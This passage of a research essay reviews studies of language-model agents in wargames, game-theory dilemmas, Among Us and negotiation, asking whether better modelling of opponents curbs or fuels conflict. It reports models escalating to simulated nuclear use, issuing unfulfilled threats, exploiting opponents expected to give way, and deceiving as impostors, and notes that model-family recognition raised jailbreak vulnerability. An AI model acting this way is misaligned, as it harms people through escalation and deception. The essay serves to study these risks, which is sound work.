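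Payne's tournament can't show whether more accurate forecasting reduces or increases conflict, because Payne didn't vary accuracy while holding the model fixed. Claude was the most accurate forecaster and reached the level of nuclear use most often, but GPT-5.2 was nearly as accurate and reached that level in only 17% of its games without a deadline. The three models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of forecasting by comparing them. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, some of which described a threat to the nation's survival, so time pressure may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 behaved differently in them.

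### Credibility, threats and accidents

Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. This rests on the three games in which a model played a copy of itself:

| Players | How credible they found each other | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
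| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

Only Claude's game fits the conclusion. The pair with the least trust in each other's signals went nuclear first. The two copies of GPT-5.2 found each other highly credible, and in 40 turns neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Each pair also played a different scenario. A safer reading is that credibility makes an agent's intentions clearer, and its effect on conflict depends on those intentions.

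The models made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that," and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them. Payne doesn't report how often models de-escalated without being threatened, so it is hard to tell whether the threats had any effect.

The accidents are better evidence for the optimists. They affected 46 turns, and only the player that had the accident knew it was one. The simulation prompted that player to consider telling its opponent, but no model did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Saying "that was an accident" might have achieved little, since a deliberate attacker could say the same. A record of the intended move that the opponent could check would have corrected the false belief.

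Older simulations also found escalation. Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were more aggressive than human national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Those models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. Payne's models described their opponents in detail and mostly accurately, but still escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic actions. These studies used different games, so they show only that better modeling and reasoning don't automatically produce restraint.

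### Telling each driver that the other will swerve

The experiment closest to a direct test used the game of Chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 1,535 high-stakes dilemmas based on a catalog of AI risks. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same choice. Each dilemma had the structure of a simple game, and each model played both sides. The models reached the best joint outcome in 61% of cases overall, 47% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 77% in Chicken. An earlier version with 2,009 scenarios gave 62% overall.

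Cobben and colleagues then gave six of the models extra information. When they told each driver in Chicken that the other had promised to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26%. When the promise was a signed, binding contract, crashes rose to 38%. The models often responded to these assurances by going straight.

This supports the pessimists' claim that agents exploit opponents they expect to give way. But the crashes happened because the information was wrong. Each driver was told that a contract bound the other to swerve, when neither was bound. If one of them had been, there could have been no crash. So the experiment shows what models do when they are confident about an opponent, but not what they would do with accurate information.

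The effect also depended on the game. Contracts raised the rate of best joint outcomes by three percentage points on average across all the games, so they must have helped enough in some games to outweigh the harm in Chicken. The third position predicts this. An assurance helps when players hold back only because they fear the other side will not cooperate, but it does harm in Chicken, where that fear makes drivers swerve.

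A trusted mediator helped far more, raising the rate by 31 points. But the mediator in these scenarios simply recommended the cooperative action, so the improvement may come mostly from how readily models follow advice rather than from how they model each other.

The models' behavior also changed when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated with itself in 98% of the Prisoner's Dilemma stories but cooperated in almost none of the games without stories, where most of the other models also defected. An agent that had studied Claude 4.5 Opus in realistic disputes would have badly misjudged it in an abstract one, much as Claude Sonnet 4 misjudged GPT-5.2 at a deadline.

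These are one-shot games in which both players know the payoffs, so neither could learn about the other over time or hide its own payoffs. In addition, the models advised the people in the stories, and might behave differently when acting for themselves.

### Knowing which model is on the other side

An AI agent may be able to predict its opponent by recognizing which model it is. In 2025 experiments summarized in EuroSafe AI's *Multi-Agent AI Safety*, Choi and colleagues found that language models can reliably identify members of their own family and of prominent families such as GPT and Claude. This ability helped the models work together, but it also made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules.

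Recognizing an opponent's model family would be most useful if each family had stable habits. Payne describes an earlier tournament of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this hurt them badly. If those habits lasted, a Gemini agent that recognized an OpenAI model could probably exploit it from the first move.

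A cooperative agent could use the same ability to protect itself. In GT-HarmBench, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 88% of the time with a copy of itself, but an average of only 67% of the time with other models. Cobben and colleagues calculated the second figure by combining answers that the models gave without being told whom they faced. If Claude 4.5 Opus could identify the models that tend to defect, it could stop cooperating with them, which would protect it from exploitation but would not restore cooperation.

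Some evidence suggests that modeling ability helps agents spot deception more than it helps them deceive. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games of Among Us. In this game, impostors secretly kill the other players, who meet to discuss what they have seen and vote out a suspect. Mirakhor asked the players at fixed points whom they suspected, which made it possible to measure skill at deceiving separately from winning.

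Among models with publicly available weights, larger ones were better at spotting impostors but no better at deceiving others when they played the impostor. Impostors were also less successful at deceiving a different model than a copy of themselves. These results fit the argument that theory of mind helps defenders more than attackers, at least when the attackers have to look harmless.

Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, expects stronger theory of mind to worsen exploitation and escalation between AI agents. The survey cites experiments in which models exploited each other or started simulated wars. None of the experiments it describes tested whether models with better theory of mind did so more often, so the prediction is plausible but not yet established.

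### Seeing intent where there is none

An agent can also reason too much about what others are thinking. Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* studies this with mathematical models of agents that reason about each other to different depths. In one game, a buyer pretends to want the item it likes less to hide its real preference from the seller. A seller that understands this trick stops drawing conclusions from the buyer's choices. This protects the seller from manipulation but also deprives it of the information an honest buyer's choices would have given it.

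In further work, Alon found that agents with a high level of theory of mind could see through bluffs but also read hidden intentions into random or harmless behavior, which Alon compares to paranoia. Something similar may have happened in Payne's games, where players interpreted accidents as aggression, though possibly only because they had no way to tell the difference.

Alon's remedy has an agent check whether its predictions about the other side are failing. If they are, it stops using its model of the opponent and switches to a fixed policy. In games where the players share some interests, this policy is the "grim trigger," which punishes the other player permanently. This threat deters more sophisticated opponents from trying to manipulate the agent, and in Alon's tests the agent did better than without the safeguard.

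The remedy could be dangerous if agents sometimes mistake innocent actions for manipulation. Suppose two harmless agents both use it, and each has a 1% chance per round of making this mistake. Over 100 rounds, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them makes it and permanently ends their cooperation. A temporary punishment would do much less damage, but it would also deter less.

### Bargains that fail

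The stakes are lower in commercial negotiation, where conflict means a lost or delayed deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares bargaining between language models with a theoretical benchmark in which rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. More capable models captured more of the available value and were less likely to accept contracts that left them worse off than no deal.

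This is encouraging for the optimists, but a stronger model may be better at arithmetic or at remembering its own limits, as well as at understanding an opponent. To show that modeling made the difference, researchers would need to vary how much information the same model gets about its counterpart.

Negotiators should sometimes walk away, as when the most a buyer will pay is 40 and the least a seller will accept is 50. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of price negotiation in which the agents' limits are private, includes such cases. An agent that always reaches a deal would do badly in them, so a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show that an agent bargains well.

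Some deals that would benefit both sides may be bound to fail as long as each side's limit stays private. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that its strongest agents still missed some gains from trade. It connects this with a 1983 theorem by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite. The theorem, which is similar to Fey and Ramsay's result about war, shows that when a buyer and a seller each have private limits, no voluntary procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever one would benefit both.

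For example, suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In the best equilibrium, the buyer offers less than its limit and the seller asks for more than its limit, so they trade only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. A sale would benefit both half the time but happens only 28% of the time, and they lose about 16% of the possible gains. No voluntary, unsubsidized procedure does better on average in this case. So more intelligent bargaining can't recover the loss, but learning the other side's limit could.

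### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how accurately the agents modeled each other and measured how often they fought. Researchers could do this with the bargaining example in which A demands part of a prize of 100, and B is either resolute or weak. Language models would play both roles, and each would lose something by fighting. Before A makes its demand, the researchers would give it a report on whether B is resolute or weak that is correct 50%, 65%, 80%, 95% or 100% of the time, and tell A how reliable the report is.

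If better modeling simply prevents conflict, wars should become steadily rarer as the reports improve. If the third position is right, a mediocre report should cause wars when A initially thinks B is probably resolute, and prevent them when A initially thinks B is probably weak. A test that compared only complete ignorance with perfect knowledge would miss any wars that mediocre reports cause.

To test the pessimistic position, researchers should give A reports that reveal what B values and let A make binding threats. They would then count how many threats A makes and how many it carries out. They should also vary whether B knows that A has seen a report, since secret knowledge could cause fights that shared knowledge would not.

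The same model should play A in every condition, so that differences in temperament between models aren't mistaken for effects of knowledge. Asking A for a forecast before each move, as in Payne's games, would show whether the reports improved its predictions. The experiment would also need many more games than Payne's total of 21, because detecting a fall in the rate of war from 40% to 30% takes roughly 350 games per condition. It should include versions with and without deadlines and stories, since both changed how models behaved.

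Newer crisis simulations could supply more realistic settings. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses a dispute over Greenland and estimates numerical preferences for eight models in each of six roles. Researchers could show one model an accurate or a distorted version of its opponent's estimated preferences. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) includes arms control scenarios, where both sides may gain from an agreement.

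Language models might also depart from the theory as Poulsen's students did. If A were perfectly informed, it would demand so much that B would be no better off accepting than fighting. A model trained on human writing might fight over such a demand because it is unfair, so even perfect information could cause wars.
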